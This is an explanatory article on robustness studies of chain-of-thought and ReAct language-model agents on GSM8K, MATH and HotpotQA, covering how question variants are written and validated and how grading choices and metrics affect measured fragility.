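# How sensitive chain-of-thought and ReAct agents are to changes in the question: robustness studies on GSM8K, MATH and HotpotQA

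## The benchmarks, the two kinds of agent and what is altered

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. A robustness study deliberately changes questions from a benchmark and checks whether a model still gives the same answer. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered question is called a variant. Researchers do these studies because a benchmark score measures how a model did on one wording of each question, and people who use the model will word questions in their own way.

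If a model answers 8 to a question about bread rolls and 16 to a reworded version, its solution may depend on wording that ought not to matter. But the rewording may have changed the problem, or the grading program may have misread a correct answer. The model might also have answered 16 to the original wording on another run, since many models vary when they get the identical question twice. And if the study used only fifty questions, a few such cases do not give a reliable percentage. A published inconsistency figure can mix all of these effects, and most of the work in interpreting it is separating them.

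### The three benchmarks

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them reserved for testing. It comes from OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. An invented problem in its style:

> A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls. She sells 20 rolls in the morning and half of the remaining rolls in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

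A GSM8K problem might involve someone who makes 36 items, has 16 left after the morning, then sells 8 and keeps 8. The problems take between two and eight such steps, and the answer is a number. People wrote the problems, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contained errors that broke them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) put the share with errors at about 5%. Faulty or unclear problems complicate robustness studies because anyone rewording them has to choose an interpretation. A sample problem in the GSM8K paper begins "Beth bakes 4, 2 dozen batches of cookies in a week". The printed solution takes this to mean four batches of two dozen each, and spelling that out would probably make the question easier.

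MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions such as the AMC 10 and the AIME, two American contests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Many of the answers are expressions. Again an invented example:

> A circle of radius 1 touches all three sides of an equilateral triangle. What is the area of the part of the triangle that lies outside the circle?

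The triangle has sides of length 2√3 and an area of 3√3, so the answer is 3√3 − π. A model could also write −π + 3√3, and a grading program has to accept either form. Hendrycks and colleagues put every final answer in a marked box, where a program can find it, and wrote rules for treating equivalent forms as equal, so 0.5 matches 1/2 and the factors of a polynomial can come in any order. The problems are also hard for people. Given an hour and no calculator for a sample of 20, a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right, and a student who disliked mathematics got 8.

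HotpotQA tests something else, the combining of facts from different texts. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that need both, which gave about 113,000 questions. For example, with an invented book and author:

> In which city was the author of the novel *The Salt Ledger* born?

A HotpotQA question might ask where the author of a novel was born. One paragraph names the author as Ines Varga, and another gives Varga's birthplace as Trieste, so the reader has to identify Varga from the first paragraph before the second is useful. Yang and colleagues found this chained pattern in 42% of a sample of 100 questions. Another 27% compared two things, such as the number of members in two bands. Some questions did not work as designed, with about 6% needing only one of the paragraphs and 2% having no answer.

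HotpotQA comes in two settings. In one, the model receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are relevant, and the other eight are distractors, included to make the relevant ones harder to find. Yang and colleagues picked the distractors by searching Wikipedia with the question, so these tend to share words with it. In the other setting, the model must find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Their 2018 model gave exactly the listed answer to 45% of test questions with ten paragraphs supplied, and to 25% with open search.

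### Chain-of-thought and ReAct

In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, a model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by placing eight worked solutions in the prompt before the question. Given the baker's problem, a model prompted this way would write something like: "The baker makes 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. After the morning she has 36 − 20 = 16. She sells half of these, so 16 − 8 = 8 are left. The answer is 8." On GSM8K, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models of the time.

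A small error can also occur at any step of a written chain. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that models could not correct their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. This may not hold for newer models, but it suggests how a trivial rewording could change the final answer by disturbing just one step.

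*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added tools by having a model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation, which is the text the action returned. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gave such an agent three actions for HotpotQA. Search returns document titles, retrieve returns the text of one document, and finish submits the answer. A run on the invented question above might go as follows.

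1. The model writes that it needs the author of *The Salt Ledger* and searches for the title. The search returns a list of documents, one of them about the novel.
2. It retrieves that document and reads that Ines Varga wrote the book.
3. It writes that it now needs Varga's birthplace, and retrieves the document about her.
4. It reads "Trieste" and finishes with that answer.

The trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions, observations and final answer. In Yao and colleagues' description, the model chooses its next move at step *t* from a context *c*ₜ, which contains everything in the run so far. When the model calls a tool, the tool's output joins the context. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it also joins the context and so influences every later choice.

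Calling CoT an agent is a stretch, since it doesn't interact with anything outside the model. In *MetaReflection*, Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) justify the label by defining a multi-step agent as one that passes through at least one intermediate state before its answer. CoT has exactly one such state, the thought, while ReAct may have many.

CoT and ReAct fail for different reasons. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs of each method, all by Google's PaLM-540B. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the CoT failures and none of the ReAct failures. Of the ReAct failures, 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

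Part of that contrast comes from the evidence each agent had. In their CoT runs, Yao and colleagues gave the model only the question, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Gupta and colleagues gave their CoT agents supplied paragraphs and their ReAct agent open Wikipedia search. Mehta's ReAct agent searched within the ten supplied paragraphs. All of these count as HotpotQA results, but a difference between CoT and ReAct in any one of them may come from the text available to each agent.

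### Where a change can enter

A study can alter the instruction template, the question, the supplied evidence or the tool results.

The template is the fixed text around the question, including any worked examples. Wei and colleagues had three people independently write the reasoning in their examples. Accuracy on GSM8K varied with the writer, but every version beat prompting without reasoning by a wide margin. Yao and colleagues reported that ReAct's performance was robust to the choice of prompt, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found it susceptible to changes as slight as substituting synonyms in the worked examples. The 2024 experiments used planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, so they do not establish how ReAct behaves on HotpotQA. They do show that a study must keep the template fixed to attribute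 changes in performance to the question.

Altering the question is the most common design in studies of GSM8K and MATH, where there is usually no other evidence to alter. HotpotQA gives researchers more to change. They can shuffle the ten paragraphs that come with each question or add another, and with ReAct they can also change what a search returns while leaving the question as it was. *AgentDiff* (2026) ran both kinds of agent on all three benchmarks and kept the model, the prompt format and the tools the same for an original and its variants, so that only the input differed.

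In ReAct, though, changing the question can also change the tool results. The question stays in the context at every step, and the model takes its search terms from it. If a variant has "book" where the original had "novel", the model may search for "book", and a tool that matches keywords, as Mehta's does, may list different documents. The model then reasons from different evidence, whereas a CoT agent given ten paragraphs has the same evidence whatever the wording. So when a ReAct agent changes its answer after a rewording, the change may come from the search tool as much as from the model, and the only way to find out is to read the trajectory.

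### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Some perturbations preserve the answer. In the baker problem, the answer is still 8 if "rolls" becomes "buns" or the question adds that the oven is four years old. Other perturbations change the answer, which becomes 7 if the baker sells 22 rolls in the morning instead of 20. Studies of both kinds are called robustness studies, but they test different abilities.

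With an answer-preserving change, a model that repeats its first answer is consistent, even if that answer is wrong. If it gives two different answers, at least one is wrong, provided that the question really stayed the same and has a single right answer. If the change alters the correct answer, repeating the first answer is a failure. A model that still answers 8 after the baker has sold 22 rolls has failed to account for the change or has reproduced a solution from its training data. The share of variants on which the model's answer changed is therefore a sensible measure of fragility only for answer-preserving changes.

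Accuracy before and after can be compared for both kinds of change, but either kind can alter the problem in unintended ways. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which may explain a drop in accuracy. They can also make the problem unrealistic. If the baker had sold 21 rolls in the morning, she would have had 15 left and would have sold seven and a half in the afternoon. Changes meant to preserve the answer can fail to do so. Swapping the baker's two sales looks like mere reordering, but it changes the problem because "half of the remaining rolls" refers to what is left after the morning sale.

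### How current models score

The leading models score close to 100% on GSM8K. CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark scores, lists GPT-5 at 99.2% and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 99.7% in entries dated April 2026, though these figures are second-hand. If 5% of the questions are faulty, as estimated, a model that matches more than 99% of the listed answers must match most of the faulty ones too. Either many of those questions still lead a sensible reader to the listed answer, or the models have seen the answers before, and the score is consistent with both. Bad questions don't explain every remaining error, since *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found real model failures hidden among the faulty items.

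Current performance on MATH is harder to establish, partly because "a MATH score" can refer to different sets of questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, uses the 1,324 test questions at the highest difficulty level, while CodeSOTA uses a subset of 500. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested averaged between 3% and 6.9%. CodeSOTA's later entries include Llama 3.1 70B at 68% and GPT-4o mini at 70.2%, both since replaced. The best indication for newer models is Epoch AI's comparison on competition problems, which includes models up to GPT-5, released in 2025. Publicly available models scored above 95% on problems with a difficulty rating of up to 5, on a different scale from MATH's five levels. Since MATH draws on similar contests, such models can probably solve most of it.

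HotpotQA appears to leave more room for improvement, though a good part of the gap to 100% depends on how answers are graded. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions with the ten paragraphs supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 81.5%, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%. These figures count an answer as correct if it contains the listed answer or the listed answer contains it. When Mehta required an exact match, Claude's score on the same runs fell to 43.6%.

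Most perturbation studies used small open models or large models that their makers have since replaced. A model that solves two thirds of the original questions is likely to have many that it only just manages to solve, and a slight change can make it fail those, whereas a model that solves 99% probably has few. A large effect in a model with three billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about a current commercial system. *AgentDiff* is recent, but seven of its ten models are open ones with between one and nine billion parameters. The other three are larger commercial systems, including MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which CodeSOTA lists at 99.6% on GSM8K.

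## Writing variants and checking that they still ask the same question

To measure fragility, researchers need variants that change a question's wording but not what it asks, and every common way of altering a question can fail to do this. The risk can be seen in the problem about the baker who makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 in the morning and half of the remaining rolls in the afternoon, and has 8 left.

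### Seven ways to alter one problem

| Operation | What must stay fixed | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Numbers, and words such as "half" | "She sells 2 rolls in the morning." The answer becomes 17. |
| Layout change | Every word, and what each number counts | "Trays: 3. Rolls: 12." Each tray may no longer hold 12. |
| Reordered sentences | What "she" and "remaining" refer to | The sales come first, then "A baker makes 3 trays". The seller may be someone else. |
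| Irrelevant sentence | All the quantities | "She sets 4 rolls aside for a neighbour." The answer may be 6. |
| Synonyms | The relations between quantities | "Three times as many" becomes "three times more". |
| Full paraphrase | All the facts, and what the question asks for | "By noon 20 rolls are left." The answer becomes 10. |
| New names and numbers | The steps of the solution | "2 trays of 8 rolls." The baker sells more than she has. |

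A typing error in "baker" doesn't change the question, but one in a number can, so a program that adds typing errors mainly has to leave the numbers alone. Layout changes are safe for most word problems but riskier in MATH, where *N* and *n* can stand for different quantities and a change of case would merge them.

Reordering sentences can change what a question means. Suppose a program moves the second sentence to the front: "She sells 20 rolls in the morning and half of the remaining rolls in the afternoon. A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" Because "a baker" usually introduces someone new, a reader could take the baker and the seller for two people. The baker would then have sold nothing and would still have 36 rolls.

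Synonyms can change the answer when they replace words in a comparison. If the problem said that the baker makes three times as many rolls as a rival who makes 12, she would still have 36. A rewrite might change this to "three times more rolls" than the rival, which some people read as four times as many. On that reading, she would start with 48 rolls and end with 14.

When a variant adds a sentence to a question, it can be hard to decide whether that sentence is irrelevant. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui et al., 2024) alters each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in eight ways. In one of the original questions, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the other nine for $2 each. The distractor variant adds that she feeds two more eggs to a parrot and a neighbour then gives her two to replace them. She still makes $18, but a solver has to subtract two eggs and add two back to work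 that out. A model that fails here may have lost track of the eggs, which is a different weakness from being misled by an irrelevant detail such as the age of an oven.

Li and colleagues also deliberately changed questions in ways that alter the answer. They added an arithmetic step, removed a necessary fact so that the right response was to point out that it was missing, or reversed the question. Reversing the baker's problem, for example, would mean giving the 8 rolls she has at the end of the day and asking how many she sold in the morning.

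### How researchers make variants

Fixed rules work well for operations such as moving sentences or inserting one from a prepared list. A rule produces the same variant every time, so other researchers can reproduce it. But these rules can't detect when an edit makes "she" refer to someone other than the baker.

Templates suit changes of number. A researcher replaces the numbers in the baker's problem with symbols, so that she makes *t* trays of *r* rolls and sells *m* in the morning. The answer is then

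(*t* × *r* − *m*) / 2

and a program can fill in new values and compute the right answer for each. The researcher also has to require that *t* × *r* − *m* is positive and even, to keep the problem realistic. GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K questions, comes from templates. They keep the steps of the solution the same.

Human editors can make changes that need judgement, as some have for MATH problems, but they are slow and expensive. Most researchers use a language model to write paraphrases, and the quality varies considerably with the model and the task. In GSM-Plus, GPT-4 wrote the variants and people checked them, correcting 18.85%. Some distractors affected the answer, while other variants contained extra changes, were too hard for grade school or made no sense as questions. Of the plain rephrasings, 97.49% passed, compared with 88.25% of the questions with distractors and 29.76%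 of the reversed questions.

Other models do worse at plain paraphrasing. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about scientific data. A program generates the questions from templates, and a language model rewords them into natural English. Researchers read 50 paraphrases from each of three models and judged 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's equivalent to the original, compared with 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. Nearly all were fluent, including 96% of Gemma's, so a fluent paraphrase may still change the meaning of the question. Gemma was the largest of the three models, which suggests that size is a poor guide to how faithfully a model paraphrases.

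### What the usual checks catch and miss

The simplest checks look for broken output. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) required each paraphrase to contain text, to differ from the original and to be at least 60% as long. If a paraphrase failed, the program tried again up to three times. Navarro Carranza then read some of the accepted paraphrases and still found some where the model had added or left out information.

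Another common check compares the numbers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program accepted a paraphrase only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise asked the model for a new one. This catches a 20 that has become a 2. It misses "By noon 20 rolls are left", which has all the same numbers but uses the 20 to count something else. It would also reject a good paraphrase that replaced "12" with "a dozen". *AgentDiff* relied on this type of check for its reordered questions, extending it to units and question words. The baker's problem with its sentences swapped would pass this check.

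An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two questions are equivalent, can in principle catch such errors because it works with whole sentences. But judges can be lenient. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of rewordings designed to make image-analysis models fail, reports that judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. The researchers then made the prompt stricter, accepted only paraphrases that received the judge's top score, and added a separate filter to remove those that differed too much from the original.

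Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, argue that earlier studies often lacked rigorous validation, and they combined several checks on paraphrases of questions from datasets including GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a different model tested for entailment in both directions, meaning that the original and the paraphrase had to imply each other. Both directions matter because a paraphrase that adds a condition may still imply the original, but the original no longer implies the paraphrase.

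Using the same model to write and judge the variants is a weakness, because a model that misreads a phrase while rewording it may misread it again while judging. The entailment test and human review give some protection. Faghih and colleagues had people review about 1,250 pairs and reported 92 to 98% agreement, depending on the dataset.

Human review isn't perfect either. For GSM-Plus, at least three people independently reviewed each of 1,000 variants, and they agreed about 90% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.567. When most variants are fine, reviewers who approve nearly everything will often agree, even if they aren't good at spotting the faulty ones.

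### Semantic drift on HotpotQA

Semantic drift is an unintended change of meaning in a variant that should be equivalent. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) directly tests how much it can matter. A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. For the test, Llama 3.1 70B paraphrased HotpotQA questions using two different prompts. One included the reference answer and an instruction that every paraphrase must have exactly that answer, while the other left the answer out. The system that answered the questions never received the reference answer.

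The system's answer exactly matched the reference on 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of paraphrases written with the answer available, and 27.4% of paraphrases written without it. The pattern was the same when any output containing the reference answer counted as correct, with accuracies of 42.0%, 42.4% and 35.4%, respectively.

The paper attributes the fall to drift and gives an example. The original question was "What nationality was Person X?" and the answer was "American". The model, which was not shown the answer, reworded the question as "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" The new question may have a different answer, since an American can have Irish or Korean ancestry, but many people would accept it as a paraphrase at a glance.

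The measured accuracy drop was 9.6 points without the precaution and 0.6 with it. Drift probably accounts for most of the difference, though the paper doesn't count the paraphrases that drifted. A model that has the answer might also write easier questions, for instance by keeping words that help the search, which would reduce the measured drop too. The researchers report finding no paraphrase that gave the answer away. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the worked solution when they asked it for variants, which may partly explain why so many of their rephrasings passed.

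Drift, where a variant no longer asks the original question, is hard to detect from the results because it looks the same as sensitivity to wording. Suppose the system answers "American" to the original and "Irish" to the variant. The grading program marks the second answer wrong because the reference answer is "American", and the change also raises the inconsistency rate. The same results would appear if the meaning had stayed the same and the new wording had confused the model. Running the variant again doesn't help, since a system that correctly answers the drifted question will probably say "Irish" every time, which will look like a stable effect of wording. A model that ignores the difference and answers "American" to both questions is counted as robust.

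Drift can also raise accuracy. GPT-4 scored 87.36% on the GSM-Plus variants it had written and 85.58% after people corrected them, so faulty variants can hide fragility as well as exaggerate it.

### Using the models' answers to check the variants

Reading every variant is impractical in a large study. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left out GSM8K and MATH because these require free-form answers. They told the model to make the paraphrases distinct, preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. They also told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which is questionable for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, because the task there is to choose the right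 continuation of a text.

To validate the roughly 265,000 paraphrases, Lunardi and colleagues looked at how 34 models answered them. For each question, they added the paraphrases one at a time and counted how many different answers each model had given so far. The count rose steadily, and in nearly the same way when they reversed the order. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. They took these results as evidence that the paraphrases were equivalent.

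This is weak evidence, because adding another paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, so the count would also rise if the paraphrases had drifted in meaning. Equal accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases suggests that they were of similar quality, but they could have been equally flawed. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan manual checks.

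Models' answers can still help identify faulty variants, because a rewording that several different models all get wrong may itself be at fault. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) flagged a paraphrase when most of the models they tested got the original right and the paraphrase wrong. They applied this test to MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded mathematics problems, and found four incorrect paraphrases in 129 groups. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, so a few bad variants can change the ranking of models with close scores.

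They also audited 15 of their own paraphrases in which GPT-4o had reworded logical connectives, for example by replacing "if and only if" with "exactly when". They found 47% of these incorrect, though 15 is too few for a reliable rate. The method would also flag a correct paraphrase that exposes a weakness common to most models, so deleting everything flagged would remove some of the fragility the study was meant to measure. Someone therefore has to read the flagged items before deleting any. The method also misses faulty paraphrases that only a few models get wrong.

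### How large a change is

Researchers often report how far a variant departs from the original, partly to compare operations at similar strength. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer text, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Token overlap, in its Jaccard form, is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. For embedding distance, a model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researcher measures the angle between the two lists as vectors.

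None of these metrics shows whether the answer has stayed the same. Changing "20" to "2" in the baker's problem deletes one of its 153 characters, a normalized edit distance of less than 0.01, but moves the answer from 8 to 17. Swapping the problem's first two sentences keeps the same set of words, so the Jaccard distance is zero, even though "she" may now refer to someone else. A full paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the answer at 8.

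Embedding distance comes closest to measuring meaning, but it is too coarse to detect many mathematical errors. "√*x* is at least 0" and "√*x* is greater than 0" use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close, but only the first is true when *x* is 0. Thomas and Thomas note that embedding similarity doesn't reveal the logical errors their method is designed to catch.

*AgentDiff* reports average edit distances of 0.078 for formatting changes, 0.257 for synonyms, 0.284 for reordering, 0.480 for full paraphrases and 0.485 for added distractors. Distractors had the highest average, although they left every original word in place, because one extra sentence adds a lot of characters to a short question. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to the kind of change, and two operations with the same distance may carry quite different risks of altering the question's meaning.

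### What to look for in a published study

- Can readers see the variants? Comparing even twenty of them with their originals will often show which kinds of error got through.
- Did the model that wrote the paraphrases have the reference answer, and did a different model judge them? Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for writing and judging, and it was also one of the 13 models they tested.
- Did people review a sample from each operation and each benchmark? The overall correction rate of 18.85% in GSM-Plus conceals pass rates that range from about 30% to 97%.
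- Is the reported effect clearly larger than the likely share of faulty variants? In Faghih and colleagues' results, accuracy on GSM8K averaged over all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the originals. If 2 to 8% of the pairs differ in meaning, drift could explain a good part of that, although the researchers report that stricter validation left their conclusions unchanged.
- What happened to rejected variants? Navarro Carranza's program put the original question back after repeated failures, so some "variants" involved no change at all, which makes a model look more robust than it is.
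- Can people still solve the variants? On a sample from GSM-Plus, human solvers scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the altered questions, which is good evidence that the corrected set was not harder or more confusing overall.

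## Scoring the answers: accuracy, inconsistency and answer matching

Researchers grade a model's answers to the original questions and their variants, then summarize the results in a few metrics. The same answers can make a model look almost unaffected by wording or quite unreliable, depending on the metric. Grading mistakes can also make the effect of changing a question look larger than it is.

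### Four measures from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and one variant of each, and gets 80 originals and 78 variants right. It answers both versions correctly for 72 questions, only the original for 8, and only the variant for 6. It gets both versions wrong for the other 14, and for 5 of these its two wrong answers differ.

Let *N* be the number of questions, *K* the number solved in both wordings, *L* the number lost (solved only in the original wording), *G* the number gained (solved only in the changed wording), and *W* the number where one wrong answer replaced another. The usual measures are as follows.

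| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (*L* − *G*) / *N* | 2 points |
| Relative performance drop | (*L* − *G*) / (*K* + *L*) | 2.5% |
| Share of pairs both solved | *K* / *N* | 72% |
| Inconsistency rate | (*L* + *G* + *W*) / *N* | 19% |

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the originals, (*K* + *L*) / *N*, minus accuracy on the variants, (*K* + *G*) / *N*. Gains offset losses in this difference, but the inconsistency rate includes both, along with the 5 changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy can therefore fall by only 2 points while 19% of the answers change.

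A reader needs the accuracy drop to check whether a published score depends on the particular wording of the benchmark's questions. The inconsistency rate is more useful to someone who will ask the model one question in their own words, because a gain on another person's question doesn't make up for a loss on theirs.

The two accuracies only set limits on the inconsistency rate. With accuracies of 80% and 78%, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 42%. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, 20% and 22%, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong whenever the answer really changes. A model that is right 99% of the time in both wordings can't have an inconsistency rate above 2%. If a study reports a higher rate for such a model, its scoring program has probably counted two forms of the same answer as different.

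A model can also have a low inconsistency rate because it is consistently wrong. Four of the weakest models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had the same score as one another on each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if they all chose the same option number every time. Consistency and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters and positively correlated (0.79) among larger models.

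### How grading errors imitate fragility

For the baker's problem, a simple grading program might take the last number in the output as the answer. It would mark "The answer is 8" right and "She has 8 left of the 36 she made" wrong. On HotpotQA, an exact-match program accepts "Trieste" but rejects "Trieste, Italy". Rewording a question can therefore change the model's score even if it changes only how the model phrases its answer.

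These errors can raise the inconsistency rate even when measured accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions correctly in both wordings, but the program wrongly rejects 5 of the original answers and 5 of the variant answers, on different questions. Measured accuracy is 95% both times, yet 10% of the pairs appear to have switched between right and wrong.

More lenient matching can accept wrong answers. A program that accepts any output containing "Trieste" would also accept "She was born in Venice, not Trieste". An LLM judge can usually handle such sentences, but it can also accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one, which would hide a real change.

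### *Flaw or Artifact?*: the same models graded in two ways

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from grading. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the six benchmarks, three were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three required free-form answers (MATH, NarrativeQA and SimpleQA).

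For each benchmark, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions into 12 templates that differed in wording, in whether options had letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Hua and colleagues compared conventional grading with grading by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

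They measured sensitivity in two ways. One was the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 templates. The other was how well the ranking of models held up from one template to another, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*M*(*M*² − 1))

Here *M* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. The value is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Hua and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of templates.

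The largest effect was on ARC-Challenge. Under conventional grading, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and mean accuracy was about 90%. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method here was log-likelihood scoring rather than string matching. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options and ignored the model's written reply. A model that would naturally begin "The correct option is" may assign little probability to a bare "B", so this comparison can be a poor guide to what it would have written. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing among four options. But the judge marked about 90% of Gemma's written answers correct under every template, so the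 low score reflected a failure of the scoring method, not a loss of the model's ability to answer.

Rankings of the same four models also became more stable on the other multiple-choice benchmarks. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. At 0.50, the order still changes a good deal, although with only four models, a couple of swaps can greatly affect the correlation.

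On MATH, by contrast, the choice of scoring method made little difference. The conventional grader simplified expressions, standardised notation and used algebra software to check whether two answers were equal. The rank correlation was 0.959 with this grader and 0.965 with the judge, and accuracy varied little across templates under either method. Strict scoring is therefore a weak explanation for inconsistency on MATH when a study matches answers this carefully.

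A judge can also introduce variation. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge grading with GPT-4o mini and got nearly the same results for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its standard deviation was small with either judge, but its apparent sensitivity was four times as high when Gemini itself was the judge (0.020) as when GPT-4o mini was (0.005).

### What the twelve templates leave open

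Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question but not the question itself. For the baker problem, one template might ask the model to solve the problem and another might ask it to work out the answer and state it clearly, with the same text about trays and rolls in both. The experiment is good evidence about prompt formats, but it doesn't show what happens when someone rewords the problem.

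Their human grading also points to changes that don't appear in the averages. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On MATH, GPT-4.1 mini was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 68% of the questions. For the other 16 questions (32%), it was right under some templates and wrong under others. Because people graded these answers, an overly strict scoring program can't explain the differences.

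Hua and colleagues read the same results as evidence that templates have minimal impact. They cite a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, which means that two templates disagreed about a fifth as often as they would have by chance. This is compatible with 68% of questions being unchanged, because a question counts as unchanged only if its result is the same under all 12 templates. If each template had an independent 3% chance of making an otherwise correct answer wrong, 31% of questions would have at least one failure. So a 32% inconsistency rate across 12 templates indicates much less sensitivity than a 32% rate between an original and a single variant. But the effect is still hard to call minimal for someone who needs the right answer to a particular question.

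### Brittlebench: splitting the variance

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes and reached a less reassuring conclusion. It used GSM8K, the programming benchmark HumanEval, and six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The main comparison covered six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

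The changes fell into four groups. Word-level changes included typing errors, extra spaces and the removal of small words such as "of". Padding added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. The last group was paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy lost under the worst change in each group, in percentage points averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

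| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones. The word-level results support this, though the changes were severe, with every word having a 50% chance of getting a typing error by default. The paraphrase results support it much less. Claude lost less than half a point even under the worst type of paraphrase. GPT-5 lost more, but it was run with minimal reasoning and scored only 74.0% on the original questions, below Qwen3 4B's 75.7%, so these runs are weak evidence about GPT-5 at full strength. Reporting the worst change in each group also exaggerates the typical effect,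 because noise usually makes the worst of several results look bad.

Grading may account for some of the largest drops. The program read multiple-choice answers only from a tag that the instructions told the model to use, so a correct letter outside the tag would have earned nothing. Quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four or five options would score higher than 10.7%. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. That is a problem for software that depends on the form, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer work out the answer.

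A percentage drop can also mislead if it isn't labeled as absolute or relative. Llama's score fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is a drop of 21.6 percentage points but a relative performance drop of 50%.

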